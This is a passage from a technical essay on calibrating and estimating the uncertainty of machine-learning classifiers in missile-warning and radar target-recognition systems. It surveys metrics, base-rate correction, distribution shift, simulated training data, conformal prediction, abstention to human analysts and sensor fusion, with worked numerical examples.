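0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.09

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 0.96 confidence adds 0.92 to the sum, while a correct one adds 0.0016. If every track has the mean confidence of its bin, the sum is 18.84 and the Brier score is 0.188.

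The ECE and the Brier score can disagree. A classifier that gave all 100 tracks a confidence of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero, because 75 answers are correct, but its scores would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.1875, practically the same as before. Lowering the confidence in the three bins to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.84 would also bring the ECE to zero, but it would improve the Brier score to 0.178, because the scores would still separate answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

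Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure for rare threats. If a classifier examines a million harmless tracks and labels 1,000 of them missiles with a confidence of 0.99, those errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the ECE, although they may be nearly all of the alarms an operator sees. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Minderer and colleagues warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased and come in many variants. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, whereas Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width in their 2017 study, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

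### Overconfidence learned in training

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with ResNet, a newer 110-layer one, on small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

The researchers suggest that the training penalty encourages overconfidence. Once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence. In the missile example, doubling the raw outputs cuts the penalty from 0.066 to 0.003 without changing any answers. Some of that extra confidence is unjustified on new images. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse. The researchers did not claim to have proved the cause, but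 they found that larger networks and weaker limits on fitting were associated with worse calibration.

Later networks did not follow this pattern. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate, including the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer designs are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of a standard set of web photographs (ImageNet), but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mainly because its confidence was too low. The older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an ECE of 0.038.

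These results do not carry over well to specialised sensors. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers of any generation. *MUSE*, a classifier for millimetre-wave radio sensing, was overconfident on all four of its data sets before correction, according to its developers' 2026 paper. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Lee and Kim tested recalibration on radar images of military vehicles, keeping only a tenth of the images. One method gave an ECE of 30% or 6%, depending on a starting assumption.

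A buyer cannot tell from a network's age or type whether its scores are too high or too low. Scores that are too low can be dangerous in missile warning because a real launch may score below the alarm threshold.

### A score for the wrong base rate

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated in the laboratory can still mislead operators because threats are rarer in operation than in the training data. Engineers often train on balanced data, with as many missiles as false tracks. If one track in 1,201 were a missile, a network that never reported a missile would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

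The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If s is the score, then

odds of a threat in use = s / (1 − s) × (prior odds in use) / (prior odds in training)

A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that a track is a threat. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of threats and false tracks, that score reflects prior odds of 1 to 1. In use, there may be only one threat for every 1,200 false tracks, roughly the ratio reported for the SBIRS satellites. The corrected odds are then 99 / 1,200 = 0.0825, which gives a threat probability of 0.0825 / 1.0825, or about 7.6%.

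| Score, calibrated on balanced data | Probability at one threat to 1,200 false tracks | Probability at one threat to 99 false tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 45% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 89% | 99% |

A display that rounds to whole percentages would show both of the last two scores as 100%. If there is one threat for every 1,200 false tracks, a classification with the first of those scores is more likely to be wrong than right.

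George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, describe a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. They suggest that an operator might correct the figures by hand to 90% and 0.01%. If the 80% came from balanced data, those corrections imply prior odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of bombers over Kiev and 40,000 to 1 against them over New York. Few operators could defend such numbers, which is a good reason to write down the prior odds in advance.

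The US Missile Defense Agency funded that work, which proposes a statistical model to replace the hand corrections. In one example with imaginary countries and warheads, a blurry object was equally likely to be any of three warhead types. Knowing which country had launched it and the type of a warhead flying beside it moved the probability of one type to anywhere between 15.5% and 66.7%. But George and colleagues designed the model so that context has little effect when the sensor reports high certainty. That is sensible only if the reported certainty is reliable, because context would do little to correct an overconfident classifier's worst errors.

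The odds formula is limited because it assumes that missiles and false tracks each look the same in use as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed.

### New backgrounds, angles and objects

Adjusting the odds cannot correct the score when the signals themselves change. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on thermal target recognition for defence, notes that a single target's infrared signature varies with the weather, the time of day, the viewpoint and the sensor's calibration. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes a similar sensitivity in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. Most public measurements of how such changes degrade classifiers come from SAR images of vehicles. Missile tracks are a different kind of data, so the figures below indicate what can go wrong, but not how often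 it would in missile warning.

For more than 25 years, the standard test in this field has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that a modern network got 99.1% of the test images right. Shaya then blanked out the central part of every image, in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned features of the ground that happen to differ between vehicle types and that appear in both the training and test images.

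A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. A network trained on two simple scenes was right on 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but on 22.8% of images from three cluttered ones. When Shaya showed the network only the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, and it relied on the background slightly more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

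A missile classifier could learn a similar shortcut. If most recorded launches of one missile type came from the same test range, the classifier could identify that type by the range's surroundings. This would not work reliably for launches from other places.

Shaya also varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another experiment, thirty vehicle types had training images from the test angle and ten did not, to imitate a real reference library that covers most vehicles at most angles but has gaps.

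| Gap to the nearest training angle | Accuracy when no type has images from the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other thirty have them | Images of missing types labelled as one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made the results worse for the vehicles still missing from it, probably because the network treated the look of the new angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the thirty types. At the 45-degree gap, it was right on 68.6% of the images of those types, so a user who checked only those images would think it fairly accurate. The angle is always known, so Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from that of the nearest reference image.

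The paper calls these errors "confident" but reports no confidence scores, and it is a single author's preprint. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about scores. It found that when clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings) changes, radar detectors' average confidence tends to overstate their accuracy. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that in object detection, wrong detections can get high scores and correct ones can get low scores.

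Operators may not notice that a classifier's confidence scores are misleading, because the true labels arrive late or never. The crew of a foreign aircraft, for example, does not confirm afterwards what it was. Zang and colleagues point out that a detector's outputs alone generally cannot establish its accuracy without some assumption about how the data have changed. Their method compares the outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. In missile warning, a real raid would also change the mix of classes the detector encounters, so the method could wrongly indicate that the detector is failing.

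### Training on simulated threats

For many threats, engineers have too few real measurements to train on. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that a ground vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the radar's frequency, the terrain, the position of the turret and even a removable fuel tank, and that nobody can measure every combination. So they trained networks only on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on measured images of the same vehicles.

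Networks trained on images from one simulator correctly classified 80.6% of the measured images. Training on images from another simulator raised this to 86.4%, and training on both sets raised it to 87.9%. Networks trained on measured images reach about 99%, so training on simulated images seems to lower accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points. The true loss is probably smaller, because part of the 99% comes from the background shared by the measured training and test images, which the simulated images did not reproduce.

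The researchers work for the firm that develops both simulators and for the French defence ministry, which funded the project. They used ready-made 3D models of the vehicles from the internet and did not tune them to the test images, which makes the result more credible. They also report similar results in a blind trial with a different radar and different targets. Earlier work on another data set, SAMPLE, shows how much tuning can matter. Its simulated images closely matched the real vehicles, and networks reached almost 95% on measured images. Camus and colleagues write that the figure fell to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions.

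The two simulators used the same 3D models and materials, but the results differed by almost six points because the simulators approximate radar reflections differently. The team could tell which simulator was better because it had measured images. Nobody can make that check for a missile that has not been measured outside its own country.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 artificial thermal images of drones. Detectors trained only on these did poorly on real thermal images, but adding as few as 100 real images to the training set helped substantially.

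Relying on simulated data can make a system's uncertainty estimates wrong, as well as its answers. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a system that estimates a set of possible orientations for a spacecraft in a photograph. The designers used synthetic images to set its margin so that the set would contain the true orientation 90% of the time. On two collections of real images, the set contained the true orientation 80.4% and 66.0% of the time. In some of the failures the set was empty, which warns the user. But in 8.0% and 18.1% of all images, respectively, the system gave a normal-looking set that did not contain the true orientation.

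### Deliberate deception

An adversary, unlike weather or terrain, can adapt to a classifier. A decoy reproduces the features that the classifier associates with a threat, which causes false alarms or hides the real object among copies. An adversary can also alter a target's signature. If the target is dimmer or cooler than the training examples, or has a different shape, the classifier may label it harmless.

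Decoys are a particular problem in space. Without air resistance, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the two cannot be told apart by trajectory. Faking a launch is harder, because the decoy has to look about as hot and bright to the satellite as a rocket motor.

Calibration does not protect against deception. If a classifier is well calibrated on ordinary objects, 5% of the answers it gives with a score of 0.95 are wrong. But an adversary who finds a decoy that reliably gets that score can build a hundred of them, and the classifier will misidentify them all.

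An attacker can also craft inputs that deep neural networks misidentify with high confidence, and in 2019 this problem had no known solution. Attackers may also tamper with the training data. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain these weaknesses and judge machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. Crafting a misleading input is easiest when the attacker can edit it directly. It is harder against a warning satellite, because the attacker would normally have to change the physical object and have the effect survive distance, atmosphere and sensor noise.

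Horowitz and colleagues also expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt machine learning slowly in this area. The contractor's claims about FORGE, the new American ground system, suggest faster adoption in data processing, which is still far from letting a neural network make nuclear decisions.

### What tests can establish

Suppose that a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials. Its true error rate, q, may still be above zero, because the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

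(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials. In 2022, Space Systems Command gave a figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month. At that rate, collecting three million would take about 38 years, and the sensors and software would change long before then.

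High scores are hard to check. Before treating a score of 0.999 as a 99.9% probability, a tester would want about 3,000 answers with that score and no errors. Even a classifier with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would fail this test 95% of the time, so a convincing test needs either more data or a classifier more accurate than the score implies.

The trials must also be independent, so n is often much smaller than the number of images. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. The test on new scenes in ATRNet-STAR used 77,791 images from only three scenes. If a classifier tends to fail on whole scenes at a time, such a test amounts to three trials. Three successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n).

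The 3/n limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. No sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so n is zero for such an attack, and the formula gives no limit on the classifier's error rate. Recent regional wars have supplied valuable data on many missiles in the air at once, but mostly from shorter-range missiles with different motors and flight paths. A large nuclear attack could also include decoys that the attacker had never shown in a test flight, attempts to blind the sensors, and nuclear explosions that disturb radar and infrared measurements. Engineers can simulate all of this, but they can't check the simulation against recordings of a real attack.

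## Methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty

Even without recordings of a large attack, engineers can correct a classifier's scores using the data they have, and they can flag signals whose scores are unreliable. These tasks differ because a classifier can be uncertain for different reasons.

### Noise in the signal and gaps in knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the signal itself. If two types of missile burned the same fuel and looked identical to a satellite for the first 20 seconds of flight, even a classifier trained on thousands of launches of both could only estimate the probability of each type during that time.

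Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If a country launches a missile with a motor that no satellite has recorded, the classifier has had no examples of that motor to learn from. Recordings of the new motor would reduce this uncertainty, whereas more recordings of two objects that look alike to the sensor would not help to tell them apart.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a classifier's aleatoric uncertainty as overlap between classes and its epistemic uncertainty as a lack of supporting training data. The comparison in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) includes a method that estimates both from the training examples most similar to the new signal. Aleatoric uncertainty is high if those examples belong to different classes, and epistemic uncertainty is high if they are all far from the signal.

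A single softmax score cannot separate the two, but several classifiers that examine the same signal can. The usual calculation relies on entropy, which for two classes is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 bit when it gives each class 50%. Then

total uncertainty = entropy of the average probability

aleatoric part = average of the separate entropies

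epistemic part = total − aleatoric

If two networks both assign a missile a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits. The networks make confident but opposite predictions, which suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

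In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) notes that researchers have no universally accepted definition of them. It introduces 13 data sets whose true uncertainty is known, to measure how much the estimates mix the two kinds. Whether uncertainty can be removed also depends on the equipment. For example, adding a radar might distinguish the look-alike missiles and so remove uncertainty that the first sensor alone never could.

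### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. It takes a trained classifier and some labelled examples that were not part of the training set. A computer then looks for a single number, the temperature T, by which to divide every raw output before the softmax step:

score of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the usual choice of T is the value that makes the correct labels of the held-out examples most probable. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that T is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident. An underconfident network needs a T below 1.

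The earlier signal had raw outputs of 4 for missile, 1 for aircraft and 0 for sun glint, which gave a missile score of 0.94. With T = 2, the outputs become 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so the missile score falls to 7.39 / 10.04, or 0.74, while the scores for aircraft and sun glint are 0.16 and 0.10. Missile still has the highest score, as it would at any temperature.

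Guo and colleagues introduced the method for modern networks in 2017 and were surprised by how well it worked. It did better than corrections with many more parameters, and left classifiers poorly calibrated on only one of their data sets, a collection of Reuters news articles.

Temperature scaling changes the scores without adding information about which answers are wrong. For a yes-or-no detector, it leaves all signals in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports results for a drone classifier that combines a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver. Temperature scaling cut the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.154 to 0.057, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance before and after scaling (an area under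 the curve of 0.496).

In one test, temperature scaling was applied to a detector of drones in thermal video. The search for the temperature T reached its upper limit of 200, which pushed every score to about 0.5. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.866 to 0.394, but scores that are all alike are useless to an operator.

The correction can fail badly when conditions change. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied two vision networks of a rescue robot in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (SAR means search and rescue). They fitted corrections on simulated images of a disaster arena and applied them to photographs of the real arena. Temperature scaling made one network's ECE 18 times larger. That network had been overconfident in simulation but was right on 98.5% of the pixels it labelled in the photographs,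 so the correction presumably lowered confidence that was justified. For the other network, isotonic regression, which fits a correction curve instead of a single number, cut the ECE on real images by 82%.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, rejects such corrections altogether, arguing that calibration error arises in training and that later rescaling cannot remove it. Given the results of Guo and of Golovchits, this is very unlikely to be true of classifiers in general, but it may well be true of the detectors in this study, which have to find people only a few tens of pixels in size.

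### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting values. Each network scores a new signal, and the ensemble's output is the average score. How much the scores differ gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Ensembles are a rough substitute for Bayesian inference, which would average over all settings of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in proportion to how plausible the training data make them. Large networks have far too many weights for an exact calculation. Two cheaper approximations start from one trained network:

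- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units and classifies the signal, then repeats this with other selections. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses the average of the runs as the answer and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty.
- The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, based on how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights change. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this requires no retraining.

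The literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) reports that ensembles significantly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar inputs, and that a 2022 comparison found ensembles best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

But networks trained on the same flawed data can make the same mistakes. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested this on radar images of vehicles, in work partly from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained an ensemble of 25 networks mostly on simulated images. With 250 measured images added, a single network correctly classified 86.2% of images of ten known vehicle types, and the ensemble 92.2%. With no measured images, the ensemble did worse than a single network, classifying 35.2% correctly compared with 43.2%. Camus and colleagues did far better with simulated images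 alone, so these particular simulations are probably part of the problem.

Evidential deep learning tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. The network gives each class an amount of evidence, e_k, of zero or more. With K classes and S equal to the total evidence plus K,

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

uncertainty u = K / S

Suppose there are two classes, drone and background. With evidence of 49 for each, both have a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty, u, is 0.02, which means the signal is ambiguous but of a familiar kind. With no evidence for either, both probabilities are still 0.5, but u is 1.

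In the test with camera, microphone and radio, Golovchits and colleagues found that evidential networks were more accurate than the best conventional combination (97.2% against 92.4%, when they averaged the three sensors' outputs). But the networks' uncertainty score, u, was no better at identifying errors than the entropy of the ordinary probabilities. With averaging, the area under the curve was 0.880 for u and 0.942 for entropy. On another collection of drone videos, u did slightly worse than the plain detection score among detections the system was confident about (0.82 against 0.87). A buyer should therefore ask for a comparison with the simple score before paying for a more elaborate one.

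Uncertainty may be harder to estimate in infrared. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a detector that also estimates how uncertain it is about a drone's position. In infrared, that estimate was almost the same whether the detector located the drone well or badly. The gap between infrared and colour video was the same for small and large targets, so a lack of pixels does not explain it.

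### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for ten vehicle types will assign an eleventh type to one of the ten unless it has a way to reject unfamiliar targets. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) complained in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* that most radar target recognition systems did not account for new kinds of target. Four years later, the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* still listed the problem under future work.

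A detector of unfamiliar inputs, or out-of-distribution detector, measures how closely a signal resembles the training data and rejects it if the match is too weak. The measure can be the distance to the nearest training examples or a quantity the classifier already computes. Flynn and colleagues used the 128 numbers that each network computes just before its raw outputs. They trained the networks to make these numbers large for the ten target types and close to zero for three other types, which served as examples of what to reject. During testing, the system rejected a vehicle if the overall size of these numbers, averaged over the networks, was below a threshold. The test included vehicle types that were not in the training data.

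The last column below is a rough conversion of the area under the curve, assuming bell curves of equal width. It does not come from their paper.

| Training images | Networks | Area under the ROC curve | Unknown vehicles caught if the system also rejects 5% of known ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.823 | 37% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.797 | 32% |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 1 | 0.912 | 61% |
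| Simulated and 250 measured | 25 | 0.952 | 76% |

Even the best version would accept about a quarter of the unknown vehicles as known types. The 250 measured images improved rejection more than the 24 extra networks did. This is a difficulty for missile warning because measured examples of the most important threats do not exist.

Resemblance also depends on which image features the network has learned to use. Shaya cites an experiment in which removing the background from radar images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. A rejection rule built on such a network's internal numbers could accept a new vehicle because the background is familiar, or reject a known vehicle because the background is new.

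*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses the epistemic uncertainty of a Bayesian network to detect radar images that an attacker has manipulated. This can work when the manipulation leaves unusual traces, but a good decoy resembles the images the network was trained on, so it doesn't raise the network's uncertainty.

An unfamiliar signal can still be a threat. In missile warning, a signal unlike anything on record could be a reflection that nobody has seen before or the first flight of a new weapon. If the software drops signals that the classifier rejects as unfamiliar, it will miss the new weapon.

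### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any trained classifier and requires labelled calibration cases that were not used in training.

The computer first gives each calibration case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true class fits the classifier's output. The simplest version, which Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, sets out along with two others, is

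nonconformity = 1 − softmax score of the true class

The cut-off is the k-th smallest of these scores. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the rule for N calibration cases and an error level ε:

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 999 calibration cases and an error level of 5%, k is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950. The computer sorts the 999 scores and takes the 950th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.85. The prediction set for a new signal then includes every class whose nonconformity would be at most 0.85, which means every class with a softmax score of at least 0.15. The signal from the temperature example had scores of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so its set is "missile or aircraft". (This assumes that the calibration cases went through the same temperature.)

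The cutoff is the 950th smallest calibration score because the new signal is the thousandth case. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a bad classifier produces large sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that the sets also grow on signals where the classifier is less certain, so a set's size indicates the classifier's uncertainty.

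*Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) describes the 95% guarantee as marginal and conditional on exchangeability. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable, as it is when all of them are independent draws from the same source. Marginal means that the 95% is an average over all such draws, not the probability that the set for one particular alarm is right.

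The average can also hide complete failure on a rare class. With one missile for every 1,200 false tracks, sets that never included "missile" would still contain the truth 99.9% of the time. The Ultralytics glossary entry *conformal prediction*, from a company that sells vision software, gives the standard remedy, a separate cut-off for each class. If engineers calibrate on missiles alone, at least 95% of future missiles will get a set that includes "missile", provided that they resemble the recorded ones. By the formula for k, an error level of 5% needs at least 19 recorded missiles, and an error level of 0.1% needs 999. With fewer, k is larger than N, no cut-off exists, and every set has to include "missile".

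Separate cut-offs still do not determine how often an alarm is right. At a 5% error level, up to 60 of the 1,200 false tracks may get prediction sets that leave out "false track". If all 60 sets contained only "missile", at most one in 61 of the "missile" sets would come from a missile. An operator sees only selected cases, and *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) makes the general point that coverage may be much lower among the cases an analyst selects for reporting.

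The guarantee also does not cover an adversary's new tactics, because the adversary chooses them to differ from past cases. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that training a classifier on manipulated examples gives smaller, more informative sets under attack. Such training helps against the kinds of manipulation the engineers anticipated.

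Results outside the laboratory vary widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) used the method to put error margins on a vision system's position estimates, aiming for the margins to contain the true position 90% of the time. On one held-out flight they did so for 716 of 790 positions, or 90.6%. The developers acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable, because the 481 calibration points came from only seven runs, and one successful flight is little evidence for the next. The spacecraft system described earlier had the same target but fell well short of it on real images.

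The rescue robot's terrain classifier failed in another way. It was right on about 58% of real image patches but gave nearly all of its probability to one class each time, so the true class often scored close to zero. Standard conformal prediction then had to include classes with scores near zero. Argüello Ron and colleagues found that every set listed every class, so the sets had perfect coverage but could not narrow down the terrain type.

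Of the methods tested, only adaptive conformal inference gave useful prediction sets at all three error levels. It enlarges or shrinks the sets according to how often recent ones missed the true label, so it needs the true labels soon after each prediction. Operators of a missile warning system can find out within the hour whether a regional launch was real, but there are no recent nuclear attacks the method could use to adjust its sets.

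In Pourkamali-Anaraki's tests on aerial images of fires, floods and similar events, temperature scaling did not consistently make prediction sets smaller. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio produced prediction sets for radar target recognition from only a small amount of measured data. A warning service would also have little measured data.

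### Passing a case to a person

Each of these methods produces a number or a set, and someone has to decide what to do when the number indicates high uncertainty or the set is too large. One option is abstention, where the software gives no answer and hands the case to a person. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the trade-off between coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

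The 100 invented tracks from the discussion of calibration show the trade-off:

| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Tracks answered | Errors among them | Tracks passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 (25%) | 0 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 17 (21%) | 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 8 (16%) | 50 |

Abstention works well only if the score that triggers it is good at identifying likely errors. This classifier is often wrong when it is confident, so the error rate falls only from 25% to 16% even though half of the tracks go to a person.

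Filtering detections by a poor uncertainty score may achieve little. In a trial on thermal video, Golovchits and colleagues discarded drone detections whose evidential uncertainty was above 0.5, which removed one false detection and 17 correct ones. The combined detector and tracker then marked a drone on 117 of the 1,735 frames that contained none, down from 290, but the conventional detector, with no uncertainty filter, did so on only 80.

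Uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training set. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested abstaining classifiers, which decline to answer when uncertain, on corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital. As the data moved further from the training set, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong", and the cases they still answered were no longer the easy ones.

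A system can also abstain without anyone noticing. The second network on the rescue robot labels a pixel only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. It labelled 6.0% of pixels in simulated images but only 1.0% in real ones, so the accompanying rise in accuracy from 54.0% to 98.5% and fall in ECE from 0.448 to 0.035 are less impressive than they look. A test report on a warning system should therefore give the abstention rate next to the error rate, both overall and for real threats alone. If one track in 1,201 is a missile, a system could abstain on every missile and still have an overall abstention rate below 0.1%.

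Engineers can set the threshold with conformal risk control, a version of conformal prediction that keeps the average of a chosen loss below a limit. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the method and suggests a loss that counts abstentions as well as errors. Like basic conformal prediction, the method assumes exchangeable cases.

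Analyst workload also limits how often a classifier can abstain. At the 2022 rate of about nine potential missile events an hour, a 10% abstention rate would send an analyst roughly one case an hour. In a large raid with unfamiliar missiles, both the number of events and the abstention rate would rise, so the analyst would have more cases to review and less time for each.

### What fits into a few seconds

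Most of the work takes place before the system goes into service.

| Method | Before use | For each new signal |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fit one number | One division per class |
| Conformal prediction | Score and sort the calibration cases | One comparison per class |
| Evidential network | Retrain with a different penalty | Almost nothing extra |
| Check on the size of internal numbers | Training that separates known from unknown | One short sum |
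| Ensemble of 25 | Train 25 networks | 24 additional runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Train one network with dropout | One run per random selection |

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction add practically no delay, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes the latter as computationally simple to apply to any model. Running a model repeatedly takes much longer. Golovchits and colleagues measured about 20 frames a second, or 0.05 seconds per frame, for their thermal drone tracker with both the conventional and the evidential detector. Twenty-five such runs, one after another, would take 1.25 seconds, which is within the two seconds that the Defense Innovation Unit would prefer for its new alert software but too slow for continuous video unless several processors shared the work. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because missile warning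 software runs on other hardware with other data, and its timings are not public.

Abstention takes the longest because an analyst has to review the case. A short-range missile can land within minutes, so the warning unit has to decide beforehand what to send the troops if the analyst has not answered in time.

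## What a second sensor adds

A warning system can also check a doubtful alarm against another sensor. The value of the check depends mainly on whether both sensors could be wrong for the same reason.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

If two sensors make their errors independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of their reports:

odds of a threat after both reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

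Independence here means that when a signal is harmless, a false alarm from one sensor does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and when a threat is real, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Two good independent sensors will still usually agree, because both respond to missiles.

For the imaginary sensor with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990. At a base rate of one in a million, one alarm makes the probability of a threat about 0.1%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become

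0.000001 × 990 × 990 = 0.98

which is a probability of about 50%.

Silence from the second sensor is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.999, or about 0.01. One alarm and one silence therefore leave the probability of an attack at about one in 100,000. But this applies only if the second sensor could have detected the missile. While a missile is still below a radar's horizon, the radar is silent whether or not there is an attack, so the probability stays at 0.1%.

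Requiring both alarms before reporting a threat has a drawback, because the system then misses about 2% of real threats instead of 1%.

### A fault that both sensors share

Suppose a fault sets off false alarms in both sensors once in 10,000 harmless cases. Independent errors coincide only once in a million cases, so the fault causes 99% of double false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a double alarm falls from about 980,000 to 9,700, and the probability of a threat falls from 50% to about 1%.

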